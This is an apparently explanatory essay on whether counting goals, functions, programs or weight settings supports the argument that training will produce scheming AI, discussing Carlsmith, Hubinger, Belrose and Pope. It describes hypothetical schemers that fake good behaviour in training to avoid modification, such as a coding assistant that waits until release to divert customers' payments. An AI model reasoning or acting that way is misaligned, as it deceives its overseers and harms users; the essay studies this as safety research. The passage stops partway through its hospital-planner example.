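# Counting goals, functions, programs or weight settings in arguments about AI scheming

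## The counting argument for scheming and what it could count

A counting argument for scheming uses the number of possible AI models of each kind to predict which kind training will produce. A schemer is a model that behaves well in training in order to keep a hidden long-term goal and gain power to pursue it later. Proponents of the argument claim that most of the models that would score well in training are schemers, so training will probably produce one.

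Estimates of the risk of scheming differ widely. In *Scheming AIs*, a report written at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, Joe Carlsmith (2023) put the chance at about 25% for a goal-directed, somewhat better than human-level model that understands its own situation and was trained with the usual methods. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024) put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously in future systems at perhaps 0.1% or less. Much of the disagreement is about what the counting argument claims there are more of. It could be counting goals, sets of habits, input-output functions, programs, or settings of a network's weights, and these counts need not agree.

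### Training and what it leaves open

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. What it does depends on its weights, the adjustable numbers in that arithmetic, and a large model can have more than a trillion of them. Developers start with random weights and adjust them by gradient descent. In each step, the network processes a batch of examples, a scoring rule rates the outputs, and the software calculates and makes the small change to each weight that would have improved the score. Researchers often call this stochastic gradient descent, or SGD, because the batches are random samples. Based on one informal conversation, Carlsmith guesses that a model with over a trillion weights might go through more than a million such updates.

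A model's scores on its training distribution, the kinds of input it meets during training, don't determine what it will do with other inputs. *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), the edited transcript of a talk by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, illustrates this with a network that sorts pictures into two classes. In training, one shape is always blue and the other always red, so a network that sorts by colour and one that sorts by shape both score perfectly. They can be distinguished only by testing them on pictures with the colours swapped. Hubinger reports that these tests always show the network has learned colour. Since both rules fit the training data equally well, the preference must come from the training method. Machine-learning researchers call such a preference an inductive bias.

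The same gap leaves room for scheming. Take a coding assistant whose developers reward it for code that passes their tests and satisfies their reviewers. Suppose that early in training it acquires a lasting desire for gold coins, Hubinger's stock example of an arbitrary goal. Later it works out that it is a model in training, and that gradient descent will alter it if it pursues coins now. So it writes excellent code until after release, when it can pursue coins through customers' payment systems and nobody is adjusting its weights. Throughout training it behaves exactly like an assistant that simply wants the code to work.

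Carlsmith sets out several requirements for such a case. The model must understand that it is in training and what training rewards. It must care about what happens after the "episode", his term for the period over which training pushes the model to do well. It must also conclude that scoring well now will bring power later, to itself or to other AIs. He regards that last requirement as far from certain, because training may keep changing a model's goals even while the model scores well for the sake of later power. The counting argument assumes that these requirements are met and concerns only which of the high-scoring models training will produce.

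### Carlsmith's argument and its hidden premise

Carlsmith sorts the high-scoring models into four kinds. The goal of a "training saint" is what training rewards, which for the coding assistant is code that passes tests and satisfies reviewers. The goal of a "misgeneralized non-training-gamer" is something else that went along with reward throughout training, perhaps short, tidy code. The goal of a "reward-on-the-episode seeker" is reward itself, and it would fool the reviewers as readily as satisfy them. A schemer has a goal beyond the episode and pursues reward as a means to it.

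A model that isn't a schemer can still be dangerous. The training saint is closest to what later sections call an aligned solution, which is a model that scores well because it wants what its trainers intended, and keeps doing so outside training. A training saint differs from an aligned solution wherever the reward did not accurately capture what the trainers intended.

What Carlsmith calls the strict counting argument then runs as follows:

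1. The three non-scheming kinds need fairly specific goals. If training rewards gold coins, a saint has to value gold coins, and a misgeneralized model has to value something that tracks them very closely.
2. A schemer can have almost any goal that reaches beyond the episode, because nearly all such goals give the same reason to play along.
3. In that sense there are "more" high-scoring schemers than high-scoring non-schemers.
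4. So, other things equal, training will probably produce a schemer.

An old objection to counting arguments is that most arrangements of car parts are not a car, yet factories build cars. Carlsmith's version partly answers this objection because he grants that training will find a model that scores well, and compares only the models that do.

The trouble lies between "there are more schemers" and "training will probably produce one". Write N for the number of high-scoring models in a group, and p for the average chance that training ends at any one member of it. Then

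odds of a schemer = (N for schemers ÷ N for non-schemers) × (p for schemers ÷ p for non-schemers).

The count supplies only the first ratio. Treating the count as the odds requires setting the second ratio to 1, which amounts to assuming that training is equally likely to select each individual model. That assumption holds for a lottery, where every ticket has the same chance, but it might not hold for training. With 999 schemers and one non-schemer, equal chances make a schemer 99.9% likely. If training were 10,000 times as likely to end at the non-schemer as at any given schemer, the chance of a schemer would fall to about 9%.

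Carlsmith brought this premise into the open himself, and he is not sure that it is a good approximation. He considers a fallback: perhaps training does favour some models, but since nobody knows which, each is equally likely to be the favourite. His reply is a man named Bob who is going out to dinner. If Bob's neighbourhood has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, and nobody knows which cuisine he prefers, the tempting guess spreads its probability over cuisines more than over restaurants. By analogy, ignorance about which of the four kinds of model training favours would pull the estimate towards a quarter for each kind, however many schemers there are. (Carlsmith's own figure of about 25% has a different origin; he describes it as a number from his gut.)

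He also gives an example of how little a huge ratio may matter. Suppose there are 2^100 schemer-like goals, roughly a million trillion trillion, for each non-schemer goal. If one step of gradient descent can halve the set of goals still in play, a hundred steps are enough to cancel the ratio, and a large training run may have a million. He made up the ratio, and the example assumes that those hundred steps select against schemers. He supports that assumption separately, by arguing that a schemer has to do extra reasoning to produce each good answer.

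Carlsmith relies on a weaker, "hazy" version of the argument, which holds that there seem to be many ways for a model to be a schemer and still score well, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless someone can explain why training would avoid it. This version doesn't use the number of possible schemers to set a specific probability.

### Four descriptions of one assistant

The strict argument concerns "individual models", and the phrase fits more than one thing. Consider the coding assistant again.

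At the lowest level, a model is a weight setting, one complete assignment of values to all its adjustable numbers. Two copies that differ in the last digit of a single weight are two weight settings, even if no user could notice the difference. In most networks, reordering the units within a layer, along with their connections, also gives a different weight setting with exactly the same outputs.

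The assistant also carries out a program, a step-by-step procedure. To sort a list of names, it might insert the names into place one at a time, or split the list in half, sort the halves and merge them. These are different programs with the same result. A network's program is the procedure its weights carry out, and many weight settings may carry out the same one.

The assistant's function is the full table of which output it gives to each input, regardless of the procedure that produces the output. The table has a row for every possible input, and the vast majority of these never come up in training. The gold-coin assistant and the honest one agree on the training rows but differ on others, such as the row where the assistant holds the payment credentials and has good evidence that nobody is watching.

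Finally, one could count goals, meaning what the assistant is trying to bring about. Many functions can go with one goal, since two assistants may both want gold coins while one is cleverer or more patient. Belrose and Pope hold that an agent's goal cannot change unless its behaviour changes in some possible situation, so on their view one function never has two goals.

Many weight settings can implement the same program, many programs can compute the same function, and many functions can fit the same goal. The goal level is the least secure, because it is disputed whether a trained network has a goal as a separate, replaceable part or only a collection of heuristics, learned habits that are active in certain contexts and that observers sum up as a goal.

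### Equal shares at one level are unequal at another

Some of these collections cannot be counted by listing their members. The space of possible goals, for example, seems infinite, and "more" has no obvious meaning when both sets being compared are infinite. A measure addresses this by giving every set of possible models a size, so that the sizes of non-overlapping sets add up. If the whole collection has size 1, the sizes can serve as probabilities. Plain counting is the simplest measure for a finite collection and gives each member the same size, while other measures give some members more than others. Carlsmith says in a footnote that he uses "count" loosely to mean a measure of this kind, and adds that a real computer allows only finitely many weight settings, so they could be counted literally.

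An invented example shows how much depends on the choice. Suppose that only sixteen weight settings score perfectly. Ten carry out program A, and two carry out program B, which works differently but gives the same output on every input. In both cases the model is an assistant that wants working code. The other four settings are schemers, and each carries out a different program with different outputs outside training. Two of them want gold coins but strike at different moments, one wants stamps, and one wants paperclips.

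| What one counts | Honest | Schemers | Schemers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight settings | 12 | 4 | 25% |
| Programs | 2 | 4 | 67% |
| Functions | 1 | 4 | 80% |
| Goals | 1 | 3 | 75% |

The sixteen networks are the same in every row. If every weight setting gets an equal share, the honest function receives twelve sixteenths and each scheming function one sixteenth. The honest function's share falls to a fifth if every function gets an equal share instead. A rule can give equal shares to both weight settings and functions only if every function has the same multiplicity, meaning the same number of weight settings behind it. Here the honest function's multiplicity is 12 and each scheming function's is 1. These numbers are made up, and with a hundred weight settings behind each scheming program, schemers would also be the majority by weight settings, at about 97%.

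This is an old problem in probability theory. Under the principle of indifference, people assign equal probability to every outcome when they have no reason to favour any, but the result depends on how they divide up the outcomes. Belrose and Pope illustrate this with dice. Assigning equal probability to the six faces gives the right answer, but a die also comes to rest in some exact orientation in space, and assigning equal probability to every orientation would predict that dice regularly land on their corners. They argue that counting faces works only because manufacturers design dice to make each face equally likely.

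Knowing the probability that a given training run ends at each weight setting would settle the matter for training. Nobody can calculate these probabilities for a large network, so people who count goals, functions, programs or weight settings are using the count as a substitute.

### Who was counting what

The early literature did not settle what was being counted. In his 2022 talk, Hubinger presented the counting argument through an analogy that he credits to Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher. In the analogy, the Christian God is looking for humans who follow the Bible. Jesus Christ, who follows it because he wants exactly what God wants, stands for a model with the trainers' goal built in. Martin Luther, who wants to find out what the Bible tells him to do and then do it, stands for a model that wants to find out what the trainers want and do it. Blaise Pascal, who has other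 interests and follows the Bible to stay out of Hell, stands for a schemer. Carlsmith does not use the distinction between the first two kinds of model.

In Hubinger's count, there is essentially one Christ, because there is only one way to want exactly what God wants. There are more Luthers, because there are several equivalent Bibles and ways of reading them. There are a huge number of Pascals, because a Pascal can care about anything as long as he cares about it over the long term. Hubinger concludes that it probably takes fewer bits, or yes-or-no choices, to specify some Pascal "in the model space" than to specify the Christ.

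"Model space" could be a space of goals, functions, programs or weight settings. The claim that there is only one Christ makes sense if we are counting goals, or perhaps functions, but not weight settings, because reordering the units of a layer gives a different weight setting for the same function. Yet Hubinger introduces the count as a first pass at simplicity, which he defines as the length of the code needed to write down the model's algorithm, and that definition concerns programs. Carlsmith reads Hubinger's notion of simplicity the same way. Hubinger then offers a more concrete version, in which all three kinds of model have the same knowledge and planning ability and differ only in a stored objective, and he compares the simplest objective available to each kind.

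A listener asked Hubinger whether "model space" meant the model's behaviour or its literal parameters. He answered that the two do not match one to one, since a network can implement the same function in several ways, but that the match is "pretty close". He said he usually meant either the space of weights or the space of functions over all inputs. Treating these as interchangeable would be harmless if every function had about the same number of weight settings, but in the sixteen-network example the two counts give schemers shares of 25% and 80%.

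Belrose and Pope read the argument as counting functions. They quoted Carlsmith's steps and gave a parallel argument about networks that fit their training data and fail on everything else, of which there are also far "more". In the discussion under the essay, Belrose said the most natural reading counts functions, grouped by the goals they correspond to. She thought that counting weight settings or programs made a weaker case for scheming, so in her view the essay had attacked the argument's strongest form.

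Hubinger rejected this reading. He wrote that he had never believed in any counting argument over functions, that such counts are not in general well defined, and that the arguments he liked had always been about parameterizations. He usually pictured a count over endless strings of bits that a computer reads as programs, an idea from the "universal prior" of information theory, though he preferred versions with a cap on computation. Challenged over the single Christ, he replied that he had been explaining the argument at a very high level. Elsewhere in the exchange he said that the count has to be over algorithms. A parameterization is any way of writing a function down in bits or adjustable numbers, so his clarified position still covers both programs and weight settings. The two counts can differ, because a program may be short to write down and yet have few weight settings that carry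 it out.

Carlsmith commits himself less than either side. In his 2024 reply to the essay, he grouped his hazy version with arguments that don't rest on a view about which goals training favours, and separated it from simplicity arguments, which depend on one. The premises of his strict version are about how wide a range of goals a schemer or a non-schemer can have, but its conclusion, that there are "more" schemers, is about models. To get from one to the other, one has to assume that roughly the same number of models have each goal.

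## Counting goals: a reasoning engine with a replaceable goal

Goals are easiest to count if all the high-scoring models share the same machinery and differ only in what they use it for. According to Carlsmith, some of the writing on schemers relies on this picture, in which a model consists of a "goal-achieving engine" and a "goal slot", and changing the goal in the slot doesn't reduce the model's ability. He doubts that human minds work like this and thinks it is an open question whether AI models will. Even so, he notes that comparisons between schemers and other models generally hold the engine constant and vary only the goal.

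### How a plan comes out

The engine holds whatever would be useful for any goal, including knowledge of the world, the ability to predict the results of actions, and skills such as writing code. The slot holds only a standard for ranking results. To make a plan, the engine proposes several courses of action and predicts the result of each. The standard scores each predicted result, and the model takes the course of action whose result scored highest.

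Suppose a user asks the coding assistant for a function that totals invoices. The engine might propose a clean function, one that memorises the answers to the visible tests, and one that quietly diverts a little money. If the slot holds "working code", the engine chooses the clean function because it works. If the slot holds "as many gold coins as possible, for all time", the engine still predicts that reviewers would catch the diversion, that gradient descent would change the goal, and that a reliable assistant will one day get access to payment systems. It therefore also chooses the clean function, because that should lead to more coins in the long run.

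The picture goes back to Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. Gradient descent is an optimizer, because it searches through weight settings. The network it produces may also be an optimizer. If so, the network has its own objective, which no programmer wrote and which is whatever training happened to find that scored well.

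Hubinger and colleagues distinguish this stored objective from the "behavioral objective", the goal that an observer would infer from what a system does. Even a brick has a behavioral objective, namely to behave like a brick. A stored objective is inside the system, so counting stored objectives is different from counting behaviours.

Their definition requires a search and a stored objective, but not a goal slot, so a system could meet it and still stop working if somebody swapped the objective. They also say they are assuming, and haven't shown, that search is enough to give a system a coherent objective. Hubinger's 2022 talk adds the swap, with three kinds of model that differ only in the stored objective.

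### Why the slot's contents barely matter in training

A small example in *Risks from Learned Optimization* shows why so many goals lead to the same behaviour. An agent starts in the bottom left corner of a three-by-three grid. Training rewards it for reaching the top left corner, A, in as few steps as possible, but it wants to reach the top right corner, B, in as many episodes as it can. If it makes a wrong move in either of the first two of its five episodes, gradient descent replaces its goal with reaching A. After the second episode, training no longer changes the agent.

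An agent that heads for B during training gets there once and then loses the goal. If it goes to A twice, it keeps the goal and can reach B in each of the remaining three episodes. Reaching B three times is better than reaching it once, so the agent chooses A.

The same calculation works for squares other than B. If the agent can move only up, down and sideways, six squares lie off the direct route to A, and an agent that wanted any one of them would go to A twice and then to its own square three times. That makes six scheming goals and one goal that training rewards, and all seven agents would behave the same way during the training episodes.

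The example works because the agent knows all the rules and has a goal that extends past the next weight update. Hubinger and colleagues set out requirements close to Carlsmith's. An agent without such a goal would take B at once. The agent must also know that it is being selected, and for what, or it would see no reason to give up B now. As Carlsmith points out, until a model knows this, training penalises a schemer's goal whenever the goal lowers its reward. So the goal must either not lower reward early in training or arise late.

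The agent must also expect the threat of modification to end, and it helps a great deal if the agent can tell when it has. Hubinger and colleagues consider an agent that cannot tell which of the five episodes it is in. They calculate that its best policy is to go to B at random more than half the time. Such an agent has less than a one in four chance of getting through two training episodes without a wrong move, so its long-term goal usually shows in training.

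Finally, playing along has to protect the goal, and Hubinger and colleagues argue that it would. Once a model devotes itself entirely to scoring well, the contents of its slot no longer affect its outputs, so training does little to change them and the goal "crystallizes". Carlsmith reports an objection he first heard from Katja Grace, another AI researcher. If the contents make no difference to the score, then nothing holds them in place either. The goal might drift from gold coins to stamps to something else while the model kept scoring well. A model that foresaw this would have less reason to play along for the sake of gold coins. The objection is awkward for the counting argument, because the same lack of effect on the score is what makes the number of scheming goals so large.

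This problem might not arise if models don't mind which AI ends up with power, or if their goals are so similar that drift hardly matters to them. Carlsmith considers several such possibilities and observes that some require much more specific goals, which weakens the claim that almost any goal could motivate scheming.

Even when all the conditions hold, "almost any long-term goal" overstates how many goals lead to scheming. A model gains from scheming only if the power it expects later is worth more to it than what it gives up now, so a goal such as filling all of space and time with some product leads to scheming far more reliably than a modest one. Some long-term goals lead a model to aim for high scores without making it a schemer. Carlsmith's example is a model that wants its developers to get pay rises and scores well because that will earn them the rises. It has a hidden long-term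 motive, but it isn't a schemer because it isn't seeking power.

The argument also assumes that a schemer can do the work as well as a model that cares about it. Carlsmith compares two workers on a factory farm, Fred, who loves the work, and Bob, an animal rights advocate who needs the wages for his cause. Bob is just as clever and strong, but he is likely to be slower and gentler with the animals, because his compassion affects how he works as well as what he is trying to achieve. If a model had a clean goal slot, changing its goal would not affect how it works in this way. If models are more like people, some scheming goals would lower the score, and training could select against them.

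### Equal shares for every goal

To turn this into a count, suppose the model has 2^50 concepts (about a thousand trillion) that could serve as goals, a figure Carlsmith uses in a related calculation. To allow for the restrictions above, suppose only one concept in a thousand makes a scheming goal. Suppose also that only two goals let a model score well without scheming, the goal the trainers reward and the goal of getting reward, and that the remaining concepts make goals that score badly and drop out.

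If every goal counts equally, schemers outnumber non-schemers by about 560 billion to one. That ratio assumes only two non-scheming goals, which is probably too few, because other goals can stand in for the intended one during training. Hubinger and colleagues describe a training environment in which pressing a button always turns on a lamp after ten seconds, and nothing else turns it on. An agent that wants light and an agent that wants button presses will both press the button as often as they can. But even with a million such stand-ins, the ratio would be about a million to one.

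The count depends on how the goals are listed. "Gold coins for ever" could be one entry, or it could be joined by "gold coins until the year 3000", "gold coins until 3001" and so on, all of which would motivate scheming. The list of goals that wouldn't motivate scheming can grow in the same way. "Code that passes the tests and pleases the reviewers" might be one goal or a hundred, depending on whether a different balance between tests and reviewers makes a different goal. Without a rule for when two goals are the same, either total can be as large as one likes. Belrose raised a similar objection with people who call the space of possible minds enormous, asking how they had established a measure on it "that isn't totally arbitrary".

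### Shorter descriptions favoured

One response is to weight goals by the length of their descriptions. A goal that takes L bits to describe gets a weight of 2^−L, so each extra bit halves the weight. The weights of an infinite list of goals can then add up to a finite total, and minor variants of a goal count for less because they take longer to specify.

Hubinger and colleagues expected a preference for short descriptions to favour misaligned goals, because misaligned goals outnumber aligned ones and so there is more chance that some will be very short. They compared training with evolution, which selected humans for spreading their genes. To care about that directly, early humans would have needed an inborn idea of DNA, because nothing in their surroundings could have taught them about it. Food and pain were much easier to specify, and humans ended up caring about those.

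An advanced AI model is in a different position from early humans, because it already understands what its trainers want. A schemer must understand this to fake it. Carlsmith asks how much must be added for the model to pursue a concept it already has. The slot can be pictured as a pointer. The model keeps its concepts in a numbered database, and the slot holds an instruction such as "go for whatever is at location 15". Writing down location k takes about log₂ k bits, so on this picture the goal at location k gets a weight of roughly 1/k.

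The result then depends on where the goals are stored. Purely for illustration, Carlsmith puts the trainers' goal at location 12,634 and reward at 35,364. If we keep the invented assumptions from the previous count and spread the scheming goals evenly through the database, the odds are as follows.

| Weight given to each goal | Odds of schemer to non-schemer |
|---|---|
| Equal | 560 billion to 1 |
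| 1/k, with the two non-scheming goals at 12,634 and 35,364 | 260 to 1 |
| 1/k, with the two non-scheming goals at 5 and 10 | 1 to 11 |

The last row is included because a model might well find it easiest to point to the things that dominated its training. Carlsmith raises this possibility and notes that it favors the trainers' goal and reward at least as much as any schemer's goal, since nothing is more prominent in training than those two. If scheming goals are among the very first entries, schemers regain the advantage. Nobody knows how a network would order such a database, or whether it has anything like one.

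Carlsmith thinks schemers probably can have simpler goals, other things equal, but he doubts that this matters much. He first estimates the maximum number of weights needed to represent a concept. If a trillion-weight model uses at most 1% of its capacity to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, each takes up no more than a million weights, or a millionth of the model. A schemer saves less than that, because it needs to represent the concept too. It saves only the difference in length between the pointer to its own goal and the pointer to a non-schemer's goal. With 2^50 concepts, an efficient encoding needs no more than 50 bits for the average pointer. At one weight per bit, a schemer saves about 50 weights at most, or one part in twenty billion.

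How much 50 bits matters depends on how training responds to simplicity. On the account Carlsmith finds most compelling, a simpler goal frees some weights for other uses, which raises the score. Freeing fifty weights out of a trillion would barely raise it. But if training halves a goal's probability for every extra bit, 50 bits change the odds by a factor of 2^50. Carlsmith understands Hubinger to be assuming something like this, but doesn't take it for granted himself. Much of the disagreement over simplicity is about this rule, and a better estimate of the length of goals would not resolve it.

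He has other grounds for doubt. If training selects strongly for the simplest goal, whatever path training takes, a model trained only to collect gold coins might end up wanting to maximise hydrogen because hydrogen was the easiest thing to specify. He finds such predictions implausible. Strong selection for simplicity would also keep replacing a schemer's goal with simpler ones after it began to play along, so playing along would not protect the goal. The models may also differ in more than the goal slot. A schemer has to work out when to cooperate and when to stop, and the machinery for this could take up more weights than the simpler goal saves.

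A short program could leave its goal unspecified and take it from whatever bits happen to follow. In that case, preferring short programs gives much the same result as counting goals.

### A random reading of the engine's predictions

Another weighting, from the online debate over the counting argument, doesn't require a list of goals. To plan, the engine must make many predictions, which the network stores as numbers. Suppose the goal slot is a linear read-out, which multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. One can then choose the weights at random and see what sort of goal this produces.

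Most random read-outs will not be close to reward. Imagine 10,000 predictions that vary independently and by equal amounts, one of them a prediction of reward. A random read-out will typically have a correlation of about 0.01 with that one. The chance of a correlation above 0.99 is less than one in 10^8,000, because nearly all the weight would have to fall on a single number. But if most of the predictions concern the distant future, most of the variation in a typical read-out will come from them. Most of a capable engine's predictions could plausibly be of this kind, since it might make many long-range predictions on the way to a decision but needs to compute a close stand-in for reward only once.

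So this weighting favours schemers, for a more specific reason than "there are many goals", but one that rests on more assumptions. The engine's predictions must take account of what is in the slot, or the model could not work out that its goal is worth protecting. The tasks must be hard enough that only a model that deliberately reasons about how to score well will succeed. The calculation also treats predictions as independent, but real predictions such as "the tests will pass", "the reviewer will approve" and "the user will come back" rise and fall together, and along with reward. If an engine has mostly predictions like these, a random read-out will be much closer to reward than the calculation suggests.

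Gradient descent wouldn't leave the read-out random, either. It starts pushing the weights towards higher reward long before the model knows enough to scheme. A random read-out is therefore a fair model of the goal slot before training, but a poor one after thousands of steps of correction.

### Why the slot makes goals the thing to count

All three weightings assume that goals are the right things to weigh. One defence of that assumption comes from the philosophy of probability. In *Explanationist Aid for the Theory of Inductive Logic* (2009), Michael Huemer tries to rescue the principle of indifference from its contradictions. In one of his examples, Sue drives 100 miles in between one and two hours. If all durations are equally likely, the chance that she took less than an hour and a half is one half. But her average speed was between 50 and 100 miles an hour, and if all speeds are equally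 likely, that chance is two thirds.

Huemer's remedy is to assign equal probabilities only at the level that explains the others. Causes take priority over their effects, earlier states over later ones, and parts over the wholes they make up. Smithson describes one of Huemer's cases in *The Principle of Indifference and Inductive Skepticism*. Someone draws a marble, which may be red, blue or green, and turns a lamp on if the marble is red and off otherwise. The chance that the lamp is on is a third, because the marble's color determines the lamp's state and the three colors are equally likely. Treating on and off as equally likely would give a half.

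In a model with a goal slot, the goal in the slot explains what the model does, so Huemer's rule would allow equal probabilities over goals but not over behaviours. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* draws a parallel with an argument about networks that fail outside their training data, which counts behaviours. The parallel fails under Huemer's rule, because someone could reject the count of failing networks and still accept the count of schemers.

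Belrose and Pope anticipated this. They reject Huemer's rule, but they think many people who worry about scheming rely on something like it, together with "goal realism", the view that goals are more fundamental than behaviour. In a later comment, Belrose called this combination the most plausible way to save the counting argument, and said the essay's attack on goal realism was meant to block it. Belrose and Pope argue, among other things, that training is unlikely to produce a separate goal slot. They also argue that goal realism would fail even for an AI with an explicit inner objective, because that objective need not match the goal that best describes the AI's behaviour.

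Even if a model does have a replaceable goal, Huemer's rule supports counting goals less than it seems to. The rule determines which level to count at, but not how to divide that level into possibilities. Smithson makes this objection about a process that has produced the same outcome on every trial so far. Huemer divides the possible laws into those with a stable chance of that outcome and all the rest. Smithson adds a law under which the chance is stable up to the present and zero from then on. This law fits the record just as well, and giving it a share of the probability changes what one should expect next. A schemer resembles Smithson's extra law because it behaves well until training ends and differently afterwards. Its probability depends on how many separate entries one gives it, which is the same problem that equal shares had with the goals of gold coins until 3000 and gold coins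 until 3001.

The rule may also apply to things more basic than goals. Another of Huemer's cases, as Smithson reports it, concerns an artificial brain in one of four million possible states, of which 100,000 are painful. Feelings depend on brain states, so each state gets an equal share of the probability. The chance that the brain is in pain is therefore 2.5%, not the third it would be if pain, pleasure and neither got equal shares. A goal in a slot depends on the network's weights in much the same way. If goals are more basic than behaviour because they explain it, weight settings are more basic than goals, and the starting weights and training data that produced those settings are more basic still. Starting weights don't require a principle of indifference, because the developers choose the distribution from which the software draws them. But the developers don't know which starting weights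 lead to which goals.

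## Whether trained networks keep a goal in a separate place

Gradient descent adjusts all of a network's weights together and doesn't set aside a place for a goal, so any such "goal slot" in a trained model must have formed on its own. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope argue that a slot would use too many resources, and that even an explicit inner objective need not determine what a model does. If they are right, a list of possible goals is a poor guide to the possible models, and counts in which schemers outnumber everything else by billions to one have little bearing on trained networks.

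### What would count as a slot

*The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) describes a version of a test that psychologists use to tell goals from habits in animals. A rat learns to run to water in a maze, and the experimenters then move the water. If the rat needs only minimal training to stop running to the old place, they take this as evidence of a goal, because the rat has combined what it wants with what it has just learned. If it keeps running there, it was following a habit.

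A slot has to meet a stricter standard, because a goal could guide behaviour flexibly without sitting in one replaceable part. Three things would show that a network has one:

- An edit in one place changes the end that the network pursues. Changing its route, or its information about where things are, is not enough.
- Its competence survives, so that it works towards the new end about as well as it worked towards the old one.
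- The change holds across contexts, including ones unlike those in which the researchers found the place to edit.

The counting argument needs all three conditions. If competence falls when the goal changes, training can select between goals, as with Carlsmith's two farm workers. If the change holds only in some situations, the network has several goals or a set of habits, so there is no single goal to count.

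The three-by-three grid from *Risks from Learned Optimization* shows the difference between an agent that stores its goal separately and one that doesn't. Suppose two agents behave identically, both walking from the bottom left corner up to the top left corner, A. One has a map, a planner and a goal entry that reads "A". If the entry is changed to "B", it walks to the top right corner instead. The other has only learned to move up from each of the two squares on its way. To send it to B, somebody would have to add moves for A and the square to its right, which amounts to teaching it the route.

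### The cost of a general-purpose engine

In *Orthogonality is expensive* (2023), the AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that keeping a goal in a separate slot takes a great deal of computation. He starts from a fully separated design, like the engine and slot except that the engine is itself divided into a world model, which predicts results, and a planner. An engineer can swap any part without disturbing the others. But the agent has to plan at every step, and with five possible moves and a plan ten moves long, it has nearly ten million sequences to compare.

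Many systems avoid this drawback through "model-free" reinforcement learning, which trains a network by reward without giving it a world model. The network learns to go more or less directly from what it observes to a good move. This makes it less flexible, since a policy learned for one reward may be very bad for another. Such a network also learns only the facts that help it get its own reward, whereas a fully general engine would have to keep knowledge that is useless for its present goal in case it was useful for another.

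Belrose and Pope quote this argument, replacing Millidge's word "orthogonality" with "separation between goal and goal-achieving engine". They add that training a whole network for a task is generally better than assembling one from separately trained modules. That is a point about how engineers should build systems. Training a network as a whole doesn't prevent its parts from specialising, so the slot in the counting argument might still form inside it.

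Millidge's claim is also weaker than Belrose and Pope's argument requires. In sentences they leave out, he puts full separation at one end of a curve and adds that humans and powerful deep-learning systems show "differing degrees of modularity". He thinks the shape of that curve at the level of ability in question is what matters. This is a good reason to doubt that a model would have a perfectly separate goal slot, but it leaves open whether an advanced model would have something close to one.

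How much learning a network avoids by leaving out a subject also depends on its task. A chess program avoids a lot by learning nothing about payment systems. The coding assistant would avoid less, because its developers trained it on a huge range of text, and predicting that text already required it to learn about payment systems, code reviewers and the training of AI models. It therefore has most of the knowledge a schemer would need, whatever its goal is.

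Carlsmith argues that pressure to adapt to many environments favours explicit reasoning about how to reach an end, while pressure to be quick in a narrow range of environments favours rules of thumb. A bond trader with the right instincts will often do better than one who reasons through every trade, though the same instincts would work badly in cryptocurrency. Developers want models that can do many things and cope with new obstacles, which favours reusable planning, but they also want speed. Carlsmith expects even somewhat superhuman models to keep some of their rules of thumb.

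Carlsmith's main evidence that general planning doesn't take too many resources is that humans can do it. A person can hear a description of an unfamiliar task and often do it decently on the first attempt. He concludes that people have some kind of "repurposable instrumental reasoning engine" and that AIs able to match them on diverse tasks should have one too. Others in the debate over his essay pointed out that humans have internal goals and sometimes scheme, so anyone arguing that AIs won't must identify a relevant difference between humans and AIs.

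The human example is better evidence for a general ability to pursue goals than for a separate place that holds the goal. Someone who takes on a task for an employer has not changed what they ultimately want. When people do change what they want, such as after a religious conversion, they keep their language and arithmetic, but their habits, friendships and sense of what is worth noticing tend to change too. Human goals therefore seem only partly separate from the rest of the mind, which is also Millidge's view.

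### Clean and messy goal-directedness

Carlsmith calls the two ends of this range clean and messy goal-directedness. A clean model divides into a goal and an engine that pursues it. In a messy one, purposeful behaviour emerges from "a tangled kludge of locally-activated heuristics, impulses, desires, and so on", and it is hard to say which parts are goals, which are beliefs and which are skills. He admits that he isn't fully clear on the distinction. Even the cleanest reasoning consists of small computations that look nothing like the pursuit of a goal, so a network can seem messy just because someone is looking at it too closely.

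He suspects that humans are somewhere in the middle. They can plan for almost anything, yet someone who did not want a cookie may still reach into the jar while walking past. A chief executive may follow the rule that honesty is the best policy without ever calculating whether honesty serves the company.

A messy model can still be dangerous, and Carlsmith again points to humans, who seek power without storing their goals in a separate place. But the messiness undermines his comparison between models. His estimate of how little a schemer gains from having a simpler goal assumes that a schemer and an honest model differ only in what a pointer refers to. In a messy model, turning one into the other might mean changing what it pays attention to, its tastes and its rules of thumb. Gradient descent moves in small steps, each of which has to lower the loss, so it might not get from one to the other.

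Scheming may also require a cleaner goal than honest work does. A model trained on human ratings to answer short requests helpfully could earn much of its reward through good local habits. A schemer's habits can't be completely fixed, because it must be ready to drop its good behaviour once it calculates that behaving well no longer serves its plans. Carlsmith gives the extreme case of AlphaStar, a system trained to play the video game StarCraft. It pursues victory flexibly in some respects and is brittle in others, and it would have to be much more goal-directed before it could play well as part of a long-term plan. Carlsmith has only "some intuition" that the standard is higher for schemers and does not press the point. If it is higher, a count that assumes every model has the same clean goal-pursuing engine takes for granted the part that is hardest for schemers to get.

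Training on long tasks could reduce that advantage for honest models. Carlsmith suggests that a model trained on month-long tasks would get used to reasoning about distant consequences, and so would already have more of the habits useful for scheming.

### The hospital planner

In their other argument, Belrose and Pope suppose that the model does have an explicit objective. They imagine a hospital system that uses a language model to generate N plans for an operation. A classifier trained on past cases estimates how likely each plan is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest estimate. Under Hubinger and colleagues' definition, this system is an optimizer with a stored objective. But "minimise the odds of a lawsuit" may be a poor description of its behaviour, which depends just as much on the plans the language model tends to propose.

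This is clearly right when N is small. Suppose the language model would generate a plan to blackmail the hospital's managers once in a billion attempts. If N is 1,000, the chance that this plan comes up for scoring is about one in a million. The system chooses among ordinary plans and favours the cautious ones.

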